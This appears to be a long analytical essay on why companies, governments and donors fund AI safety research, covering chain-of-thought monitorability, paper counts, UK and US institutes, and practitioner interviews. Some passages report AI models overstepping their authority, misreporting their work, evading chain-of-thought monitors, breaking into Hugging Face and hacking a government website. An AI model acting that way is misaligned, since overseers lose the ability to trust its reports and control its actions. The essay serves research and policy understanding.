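A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and raising that chance to one in eight lowers the perplexity to 8. Developers spend enormous sums to lower perplexity because models that predict text better tend to be more capable at almost everything, including reasoning that they don't write out. The imaginary model with a forty-step plan had to write down seven intermediate results when it could manage five steps internally, but it would need to write down only one if it could manage twenty.

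This is more worrying for the instrumental justification than a single bad training method would be. A developer can stop rewarding the reasoning or abandon a risky design, but it can't give up better pretraining without losing a main source of progress. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it calls its two measures imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

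Cost pushes developers the same way. Inc. Russia also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a larger one that wrote little. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing. Suppose it writes 8,000 tokens per request at $2 per million, while the larger model writes 1,000 at $10 per million. Each request then costs 1.6 cents with the smaller model and 1 cent with the larger one. At ten million requests a day, a company that chose the smaller model would pay an alignment tax of $60,000 a day for readable reasoning that began as a free by-product. Its customers would probably also wait longer for answers they liked no better.

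Researchers may be able to restore some of the readability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards reasoning for helping a reader predict the model's output. The reward does not come from a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it also helped models without this damage. If it also works on the largest models, developers will still have to decide whether to pay for a training stage whose main benefit is not visible to customers.

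Pachocki has offered a different reason to invest in monitoring. At Astra's launch, he promised that OpenAI would not let its ability to monitor alignment fall below a certain level. TechRadar quotes him as saying, "We will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence." In his essay, he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress in general. If OpenAI keeps the promise, monitoring research will again become useful to capability development, because the company will need it before it can build a larger model.

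The strength of this incentive depends on where the limit lies, and neither the promise nor the system card gives a figure. The card also allows monitoring to decline further if OpenAI finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, but it said this was because the model overstepped its authority and misreported its work, faults that customers would also notice. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the passages of its system card that thezvi quotes.

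## Which safety research companies, governments and donors pay for

OpenAI may have to pay for monitoring research before it can build a larger model, but a company can release its next product without solving most safety problems. If companies fund safety research mainly for its usefulness, we would expect them to publish a lot about following instructions and little about dangers that no customer has encountered. Two groups of researchers have counted papers in ways that partly test this prediction. The evidence on governments and donors comes mostly from budgets and the wording of announcements.

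### What three leading companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, as well as a preprint server for papers with safety-related titles and a first author at one of the three. They included research that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse, and excluded research on reducing the risks of systems already in use.

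This gave them 80 papers, which they sorted into 11 topics. They judged what a company could gain from each topic through a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or more useful products. The table shows the number of papers and summarises their judgements about products.

| Topic | Papers | Expected effect on products |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, including RLHF and debate | 31 | Much more helpful models |
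| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, possibly large |
| Robustness (behaving acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some lessons for improving models |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Could make models less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More dependable models, new markets |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods that allow stronger guarantees) | 2 | Little in the near future |
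| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Little |
| Model organisms (simple models built with a fault, for study) | 1 | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Growing as agents spread |
| Control (preventing harm even from a misaligned model) | 0 | Little |

Delaney and colleagues expected six of these topics to make products more useful, at least indirectly. Those six account for 72 of the 80 papers, and the other five for 8. This roughly fits the instrumental explanation. But the same researchers counted the papers and judged the topics' usefulness, and without interpretability, whose benefits they considered indirect, the total falls from 72 to 53.

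A topic's usefulness also poorly predicts how many papers the companies published on it. Honest models would make up fewer answers and could open new markets, yet the three companies published only three papers on honesty. They published far more on interpretability, mainly because Anthropic wrote 12 of those papers. Delaney and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's values and history may explain this better than incentives that every company shares. Amodei's essay making the commercial case for interpretability came out in 2025, after all these papers.

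Some topics had few papers because they were new or difficult. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly framed as control research. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues had posted it in December 2023, so companies had about seven months to publish follow-up work before the count ended. Power-seeking was hard to study in models that couldn't yet carry out long plans. Safety by design would require an alternative to deep learning, and none had been well researched, even at universities.

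For model organisms, commercial incentives are a better explanation. The research uses simple models, so it is not especially hard. But a company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public and encourage regulation. If one of its products later causes an accident, the research could also help show that the company knew of the danger and was negligent.

Regulation can also make a topic commercially attractive. Several governments have considered requiring companies to explain automated decisions, which would give an advantage to companies with better interpretability tools. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of some models, and a company that develops evaluations can influence what regulators ask for. It might use that influence to make the tests better suited to its technical systems or easier to pass. Nine papers on evaluations are therefore good news only if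 the evaluations are rigorous, and counting papers doesn't measure rigor.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that bring returns soon. However, their largest topic, human feedback, includes both RLHF, which improves a product within months, and debate between AI systems, which is still speculative. If most of the 31 papers on this topic were about debate, they would be evidence that companies also fund safety research with distant and uncertain rewards.

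### What a count of papers misses

Companies don't publish all their safety research. A finding that makes models both safer and more capable could help competitors, and a new defence against jailbreaks could help attackers. Interpretability is less risky to publish. If a company ran 20 projects on honesty and 20 on interpretability, but published only 3 on honesty and 15 on interpretability, a reader of its papers would conclude that it cared five times as much about interpretability. Since companies have most reason to hide the work that helps them compete, their research as a whole may be more commercial than the part they publish.

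The search also missed relevant papers, including those on Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation between AI agents. These papers did not meet the search criteria, in one case because the title contained none of the chosen words. So the zero for multi-agent safety means only that the search found no papers. A count of papers also cannot measure money or computing power, such as the 20% of its computing that OpenAI pledged to alignment in 2023.

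Delaney and colleagues analyzed incentives and predicted that companies would do more research on honesty, control, power-seeking and unlearning, while model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would remain neglected. The prediction about control looks correct so far. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra and its sabotage tests both count as control, and the company had a commercial reason to do such work after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

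This supports the instrumental justification, because a topic with no product value in 2024 became useful once models could do more damage. But the change came after agents had begun to cause trouble, and research that starts then may be too late to prevent a failure that happens only once. Research on model organisms has done somewhat better than incentives suggested, at least at Anthropic, as its exercise with planted faults shows. But these are individual examples, and we can infer little from them about how the three companies now divide their effort.

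### Harm to the people who use AI

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for neglect in research on what happens once people use AI products, which Delaney's team had deliberately left out. Their database covers January 2020 to March 2025 and contains 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They filtered the papers by keyword and then used a language model to identify 1,178 as research on safety and reliability.

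Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so OpenAI received half a paper if two of the four authors worked there. Safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so companies were not neglecting safety in general. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each received more citations for such work than any of the universities.

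The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. Only 4% of their papers, compared with 6% of universities' papers, mentioned any of a set of high-risk subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. The main counts are easier to compare as shares of each group's total output.

| Subject | Company papers | Per 1,000 company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
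|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 16 | 28 | 8 |
| Finance | 9 | 6 | 36 | 10 |
| Medicine | 9 | 6 | 53 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 5 | 53 | 15 |
| Sycophancy, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

Companies wrote about hallucinations and coding errors at twice the rate universities did, and about misinformation at a third of the rate. This is some of the best evidence that usefulness influences what companies study, because made-up answers and broken code annoy paying customers, while misinformation and phishing mostly harm people who never bought the product.

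The last row fits this pattern less well, because universities have no chatbots to sell but wrote about sycophancy, persuasion and addiction no more often than companies did. None of the papers in the database examined addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them, although families had already sued Character.AI over teenagers who harmed themselves after becoming attached to its bots. University researchers may have found these subjects hard to study because only the companies have full records of how people use their products. But companies have a reason to avoid the research, since publishing evidence of harm could bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

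The counts come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, so they include papers unrelated to safety. Strauss and colleagues classed only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones as safety research. Their database also seems to have missed the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. That omission hardly affects the number of papers, but it would matter a lot when comparing citations.

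Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, their term for a preoccupation with existential risks such as AI escaping human control. The second cause has little to do with usefulness. People who fear a catastrophe have a direct justification for studying the model itself, and they may pay less attention to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. If Strauss and colleagues are right, some of what looks like commercial neglect results from efforts to prevent a different harm.

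A funder could draw conflicting lessons from the two studies. Delaney and colleagues warn that topics such as model organisms may progress slowly without outside support, though they don't recommend what to fund. Strauss and colleagues think speculative dangers already get too much attention. Both groups find that companies concentrate on alignment and testing, and they disagree mostly about which harms matter.

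Commercial value thus explains the broad division in the first study and the contrast between accuracy and misinformation in the second. Company history, difficulty and lack of data better explain the popularity of interpretability, the scarcity of work on honesty, and the universities' own neglect of sycophancy.

### The British fund

British ministers have defended alignment research mainly as a way to build trust and speed adoption. But in the Alignment Project's call for proposals, the UK AI Security Institute defined the scope by the dangers of misaligned AI. One of the project's two goals is to prevent a system from doing harm even when it attempts to, which Delaney's team called control. This suggests that the ministers' argument did not decide which research to fund, since it should have favoured work that reassures customers.

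The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the projects were chosen. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, sent the full proposals to expert reviewers, and funded 60. Commercial value was not one of the five criteria, though a useful product could count towards actionability.

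Two of the projects that the institute publicised give some idea of the range. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building what it calls Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and LawZero trains the checker to pursue aims of its own as little as possible. This work is an example of safety by design, a subject on which the three companies had published only two papers. The second project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, studies rules and incentives for AI systems, including whether a system should sometimes forget what it has learned about people.

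In the third project, the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are developing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. The new optimiser's solutions should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards aligned ones. The project will also test whether a related change to the model speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, companies would have a reason to adopt the method whether or not it made models safer, and the fund would have paid for a capability externality.

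The fund is some evidence that a government can raise money with one argument and decide how to spend it with another. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, even though the institute would choose projects by the danger they addressed. But a contribution of that size is a cheap way to gain a good reputation, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would pay for such research on a large scale.

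The AI Security Institute's fund, *The Alignment Project*, has been harder to keep going. In February 2026 the UK government announced a second round for that summer. By August, however, the institute was telling applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The project's page also listed venture capital among the benefits for researchers, to speed up "commercial alignment solutions", and that part of the offer favours safety work that can be sold.

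### Trust and security in the 2026 Budget

Two months later the British government allocated far more money to AI security. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists more than £415 million.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre for finding exposed and vulnerable computer systems | £70 million |
| First phase of a National Cyber Shield | £60 million |

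Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports another £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The £120 million for the institute is more than four times the Alignment Project's first round, but the institute also tests models before release, and the figure doesn't separate testing from alignment research. Most of the other money is for protection against biological threats and cyberattacks.

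The official reasons were again largely instrumental. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argued that the country would gain the economic benefits of AI only if it could withstand the threats, and that the package would give investors confidence and help drive adoption. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked for more money for the institute in its Budget submission. The industry was lobbying for a body that looks for faults in its products, much as the instrumental argument would predict.

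Fear of AI probably also helped secure the funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in September a rogue OpenAI model was found to have hacked an Australian government health statistics website. On October 22, two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP. A government worried about these events could honestly have justified the same spending by the harm it would prevent. The Budget's wording is therefore weak evidence of which reason persuaded the Treasury.

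### The American institute changes its name

The wording changed more abruptly in the United States. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security and said the centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation".

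CAISI kept much of the safety testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. But the statement also gave it work related to competition between countries. It was to assess rival countries' AI systems and their adoption, search those systems for hidden backdoors, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and help the United States dominate international standards.

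The statement told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks". A test can demonstrate that a model helps a novice make a toxin, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a model will deceive its developers in some future situation. None of the centre's six tasks mentions alignment.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the "core mission" continuing under a new name, with support from both parties and from industry. The centre's list of tasks partly supports both views, since it kept the tests of dangerous capabilities but lost the broader purpose implied by the word "safety".

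The government's AI Action Plan, published the following month, backed research on interpretability, control and robustness. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* presents the plan as a way to win a race for "global dominance". These topics suit that argument because an army has an obvious use for systems that withstand attack, stay under control and make decisions its officers can understand. Research on model organisms would be harder to defend this way. Interpretability and robustness were already among the best-covered topics in the companies' research, but Delaney's team had found no company papers on control, so the argument from national strength won support for at least one neglected topic.

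New work for CAISI in early 2026 followed the same reasoning. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that people will adopt agents slowly unless they are confident that agents are reliable, and offers research on agent security as part of the answer. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI agreed in March to help federal agencies assess the security and reliability of AI tools before and after adopting them. Both projects could prevent real harm, and both concern faults that a buyer would want fixed.

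### CAISI in late 2026

The new argument won CAISI support in Congress. Senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in February 2026 to give it a permanent legal basis. One of them, Maria Cantwell, said the bill would ensure that the country "leads in AI-driven innovation and competitiveness" (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). In June a House committee advanced a bill with a similar purpose (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

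Political support brought little money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. The House bill would raise this to $20 million, while an earlier draft of a broader bill had proposed $100 million. According to Transformer, the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, and none from CAISI.

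The White House also limited CAISI's independence. Transformer reports that in April the administration removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it disliked Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Testing continued, but no law requires the companies or the rest of the government to act on the results.

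On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same six tasks as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". Anyone who tracked American safety research by searching programme names for "AI safety" would have recorded a cut in 2025, even though the testing continued. They would have missed a real cut in 2026, when published assessments ended without a change of name.

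According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent director in November, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials would alter or tone down findings to please technology companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more support.

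The critics' worry applies to instrumental arguments in general. An office that exists to help American AI succeed has little reason to announce that a leading American model is dangerous, but it can criticise a Chinese model without that conflict. In late November the centre's web page still featured its assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. That assessment may have come out before publication stopped, so it is weak evidence of favouritism. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth.

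The new justification does not explain all of this. The British government also talks constantly about adoption and growth, and its institute also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, yet that institute has a much larger budget and more influence than the American one. The dispute with Anthropic had more to do with politics than with research priorities. The American institute might also have lost all its funding in 2025 if it had still been called the AI Safety Institute, in which case the new name preserved the testing that remains.

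### Whether donors fill the gaps

Donors don't need a product or a national advantage from the research they support, so they are well placed to fund what companies and governments leave out. Delaney and colleagues suggest that funders who know what companies are likely to study can support different research instead of duplicating it. Other considerations they list are how promising the research is, whether it has other benefits or could do harm, and whether the funder is the right institution to support it.

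A capability externality can count as both an extra benefit and a possible harm. Delaney and colleagues give the example of METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI agents can copy themselves and operate independently. Such tests provide warning of a serious danger, but they also give developers a clear target for building more independent agents. A donor who refused to support any work with this side effect would lose the warning these tests provide.

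Philanthropic and private funders, including Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and Renaissance Philanthropy, helped pay for the British Alignment Project. Its five published selection criteria didn't include a separate test for capability side effects, though reviewers may have considered them under another criterion. Because these funders pooled their money with governments and AI companies, the list of grants doesn't show which funder alone would have paid for Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser or for LawZero.

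Outside organisations have filled at least some of the gaps in the companies' research. Greenblatt's team at Redwood Research began work on control before the three companies had published any papers on it. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit, supports research relevant to multi-agent safety, and in 2024 its board included Amodei and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind. This suggests some company leaders thought the subject important even though their companies had published little on it. A British government agency committed £59 million to safety by design, through a programme seeking mathematical guarantees of safety. That is about twice the value of the Alignment Project's first round.

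Other gaps remain that money could not easily fill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely enough to design safer systems. It moved away from this work after becoming pessimistic about getting results in time.

Donors may also have reason to fund a popular topic if companies have a conflict of interest. Delaney and colleagues think outside support for safety evaluations might be valuable however much companies spend on them, because a company benefits from a test it can pass. Paying an independent firm to design the tests only partly solves this, since the firm may win more business if its tests are easy. A company might therefore pay for a whole project without help and still produce less safety than an independent group would with the same project.

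Research on harm to users needs access to company data as well as money. A donor can pay a university to study whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it, but only the company has the full record of their conversations. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved researchers limited samples with users' identities protected, let accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and allow regulators to demand the rest. Companies would receive some legal protection in return, because the records could be used against them in court.

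## Surveys and interviews on how safety staff make their case

Public announcements give the reasons that governments and companies want outsiders to hear, but safety staff also have to persuade their own colleagues, often shortly before a product launch. Researchers have been interviewing these staff since at least 2019. Most of the interviewees worked on fairness, transparency or privacy, which companies call responsible AI, so their experience is only indirect evidence about alignment teams.

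### Promising a better product

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people after contacting more than 150. Many of the others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Most of the 25 worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology companies with at least 6,000 employees. Four worked in machine learning but did not focus on responsible AI. Ali's team gave all 25 pseudonyms.

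Interviewees mostly found product teams friendly but had little power over them. Product managers decided how to spend time and money, and had launch dates to meet. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams because she thought such words were loaded. Instead, she told them "I'm here to help you make a better product," which in her experience everyone could support.

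Kate used the instrumental justification, which helped her with colleagues who might have resisted a moral argument. Some teams feared that making a model fairer would make it less accurate. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, often encountered this fear but did not find that his suggestions made models worse in practice. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but if he was right, ethics staff could honestly tell teams that many of the changes they suggest would reduce accuracy only slightly.

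Safety staff have a harder time promising a better product when their best advice is not to build it. Several interviewees described an ethical problem that the company could have solved only by leaving AI out of the feature. Others had suggestions that would have delayed a launch. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said nobody there opposed her suggestions, but teams would tell her they had no time. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when major changes were hard to make. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage.

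The argument also fails with managers who think their product is already good. Siva, a director at a large technology company, told Ali's team that he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because each product group had its own standards and launch metrics. He said ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised the algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias.

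Other managers may not know there is anyone to consult. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Only one of the six who replied had.

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) had earlier interviewed people working on ethics inside technology companies, including "ethics owners", the staff responsible for it. They warned that the industry might absorb ethics into its older commitments to meritocracy, to technology as the solution to most problems, and to the market as the judge of what companies should do. Kate's choice of words is an example of how this could happen. If everyone discusses fairness as a kind of product quality, it becomes difficult to raise an unfairness that no customer minds.

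### Arguing in the company's numbers

Staff also have to show results, which companies usually measure by sales or use. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. They recruited some participants through recommendations from earlier ones, so the sample may overrepresent people who knew each other. Twenty-one participants lived in the United States. Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs.

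People in product teams often had to describe this work in terms of standard measures such as clicks, new users and churn (the rate at which customers leave). These measures can fail to capture the work's benefits. For example, a change that stops a hiring tool from rejecting qualified women may not produce more clicks. Some interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having no metrics.

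Others argued that getting caught would be expensive for the company. They told managers that fixing a problem before launch was much cheaper than fixing it afterwards, or asked in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" (ProPublica is an American investigative news organisation). This is close to a direct justification, because it is about preventing harm, but the company counts only the harm it might have to pay for. The argument should therefore work best for harms that a journalist could discover and explain to readers.

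Even then, the evidence may not satisfy a company that earns money from keeping people on its platform. James, a doctoral student in Ali's study, had interned at such a company. His job was to assess whether adding friction to slow users down could make its AI products more responsible. To persuade managers, his team had to show that the company would lose more money without the friction than with it, and he never saw anyone produce evidence that strong.

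Suppose friction would cost the company $2 million a quarter and a scandal would cost it $50 million. If friction would prevent the scandal, it pays for itself only if the chance of a scandal is above 4% per quarter. Such a small probability is hard to estimate, and as long as nobody can, the company keeps the $2 million. Harm to people outside the company counts only if it causes a scandal.

### What commercial arguments achieve

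Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. Many practitioners said that one of their main ways of persuading leaders to invest was to point to long-term benefits, such as customer trust and a better reputation. Regulation also helped, because staff could present the work as a condition for entering a market. Customer requests helped too, and in two of the studies, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once managers saw that customers wanted it.

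Practices improved over this period. In studies published before 2023, fairness testing usually depended on a few determined individuals. Later studies describe dedicated staff and established procedures, and some companies had begun to judge employees partly on how well they documented their work. The review cannot separate the possible causes of these changes. Supporters of the instrumental justification could credit years of arguing that responsible AI was good for business, but new laws and growing public concern encouraged the same changes.

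Practitioners in many of the studies thought that arguments from profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. Deng and colleagues cite cases of companies adopting ethical practices only where these suited the business, or using fairness tools mainly for public relations. They also cite Metcalf's finding that some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for harmful biases. Staff who follow that instruction will prioritize the problems most likely to reach the news over those that hurt the most people.

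These findings are mostly practitioners' own impressions. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so there is little evidence about what would have happened if the same people had made a moral argument. Staff also blamed superficial work on a lack of time and money, and more than 120 of the studies found that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than their other AI work. A team with only two days to test a model for bias will probably do a superficial job, whichever argument it used to get that time.

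### Who takes the risk of objecting

Someone who relies on persuasion also takes a personal risk when it fails. In Ali's study, promotions often depended on launches and metrics, so helping to delay a product could damage an employee's career. Sam said that arguing loudly for slowing down was "a risky thing to do". Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if an ethical problem got in the way of a launch.

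Dave had started his company's work on AI ethics but eventually left. He realised that if a serious problem appeared around a launch, he would be the one to find it and would probably have to blow the whistle without any protection. Interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure, partly because their experience of discrimination made them more likely to speak up.

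Frequent reorganisations made the problem worse. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. When a project moves to a new manager, an engineer can point to working code, but an ethics worker may lose the relationships that made colleagues listen.

In Rakova's study, volunteers had trouble getting credit for responsible AI work in their performance reviews, although some had found possible bias in models about to be deployed. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, but Rakova and colleagues do not say why.

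A good commercial argument may not help much in these situations. Safety staff who have always offered to improve products can find it awkward to ask a team to cancel one. They need authority to do that, and both groups of researchers heard proposals for providing it. A few of Ali's interviewees worked at companies that required an assessment early in each project and sent sensitive ones to a committee. At a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted people at many levels to have the power to veto an AI system.

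*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from past disasters in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It recommends senior roles for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for problems. A company that followed this advice would pay some employees to slow it down, and it would be hard to justify their jobs by the number of products they help launch.

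### From ethics teams to alignment teams

Alignment researchers may not have the same experience. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses the links between more than 6,000 papers and finds that AI safety and AI ethics are largely separate communities with fragile connections. Rakova and colleagues also excluded people who only did research, which would rule out many alignment researchers. According to Deng and colleagues, the tasks that researchers had studied most often were testing for fairness, making models explainable and documenting them.

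Alignment researchers at some companies may also have less need to disguise their concerns. Anthropic's chief executive writes publicly about catastrophic risk, so an employee there can presumably mention it in a meeting without seeming eccentric. Kate, by contrast, had to avoid the word "ethics" with people who might have stopped listening if she used it.

But launch dates and metrics can also be obstacles for alignment staff. When OpenAI launched its flattering version of GPT-4o despite expert testers' unease, it trusted the metrics, much as the managers in Ali's study did. Metrics could be an even bigger obstacle for alignment teams than for fairness teams, because alignment teams often worry about failures that have not happened yet.

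In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) studied a group closer to alignment researchers. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about a third of them technical, and interviewed 17. About 71% of those surveyed worked in universities, and only one interviewee worked in industry. The study is about whether the field should do more experiments and interviews with people, so it does not establish how researchers justify their work to employers.

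The interviews suggest that the preference for numbers extends beyond product managers. One interviewee complained that people in the field have an "obsession with a single metric", and several technical researchers criticised the habit of reducing complicated harms to one score. Technical researchers also tended to value research with human subjects less than others did. Alignment researchers may therefore favour work that is easy to measure even when no manager asks them to.

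### What alignment researchers think of capability work

AE Studio, which argues that some safety methods can also improve capability, surveyed alignment researchers in spring 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 people, recruited almost entirely by posting on LessWrong. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, then predicted how far the alignment community as a whole would agree.

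Two of the statements were about capability:

- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

Most respondents disagreed with both statements. They also expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capability work than those colleagues were. Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents thought capability research was moving so fast that alignment research would hardly speed it up. Respondents weren't asked to explain these answers, so this is a guess.

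One reader objected to the statements' extreme wording. "Some probability" could mean one chance in a million, and "mutually exclusive" means that nobody could ever do both. A researcher who turned down every project with more than a 5% chance of speeding up AI would still disagree with the first statement, and so would one who chose projects because they improved products. The answers therefore show that few respondents held the strictest view, but not how many accepted the instrumental justification.

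The wording is harder to blame for the mistaken predictions, because respondents were predicting reactions to the same statements they had answered themselves. But they may have read a statement literally when answering for themselves and as a test of loyalty when guessing what others would say. A better survey would give exact figures, for example by asking whether someone would take on a project that halved a specific risk but had a 10% chance of bringing powerful AI forward by a month.

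If researchers do overestimate other researchers' hostility, they might play down a project's usefulness when talking to them, just as Kate played down ethics when talking to product managers. One audience could then see the project as purely protective, while another sees it as purely commercial.

More than 60% of respondents also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. This is compatible with their other answers, because a person can want governments to slow the whole industry and still see no point in one alignment researcher giving up a useful project while everyone else carries on.

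The sample may not represent the people whose decisions matter most. A reader who had abandoned the survey suspected that it had attracted junior researchers and people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and 18% were leading or helping to lead an organisation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had at least one respondent, but possibly very few. AE Studio also had an interest in the result because it was seeking support for its own approach to alignment.

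### Whether an instrumental argument puts people off

Interviews and surveys record what people believe about an argument. Researchers can measure its effects by randomly assigning people to read different versions of it. Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan did this for workplace diversity, which companies also defend in two ways. The business case is that diversity improves a company's performance, and the fairness case is that it is the right thing to do. According to Carrier Management (2022), about 80% of Fortune 500 companies made the business case in their online statements and fewer than 5% made the fairness case.

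*The business case for diversity backfires* (Georgeac and Rattan, 2022) tested how statements that justify diversity by its benefits to business affected people from groups that companies say they want to recruit. Participants read a statement from an invented company and reported how much they would expect to belong there.

| Participants | Effect of reading the business case |
|---|---|
| 151 LGBTQ+ professionals | Expected to belong less than after reading the fairness case, and found the company less attractive |
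| 371 job seekers in science and technology | Women expected to belong less, but men did not |
| 509 women in science and technology | Expected to belong less, apparently because they feared being judged as women |
| 480 African American students | Expected to belong less than after reading the fairness case or no justification |
| 1,019 people, including White Americans | Smaller changes in wording had a similar effect on African Americans, and White Americans also seemed to find the business case threatening |

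Rattan has suggested that companies might do best to give no justification for valuing diversity. A company that explains why diversity is profitable implies that whether to value it is an open question, and that the company's welcome might depend on the answer. The profits are also uncertain. In a World Economic Forum article (2021), the management scholar Robin Ely said that no scientific study had shown that diversity directly causes higher profits.

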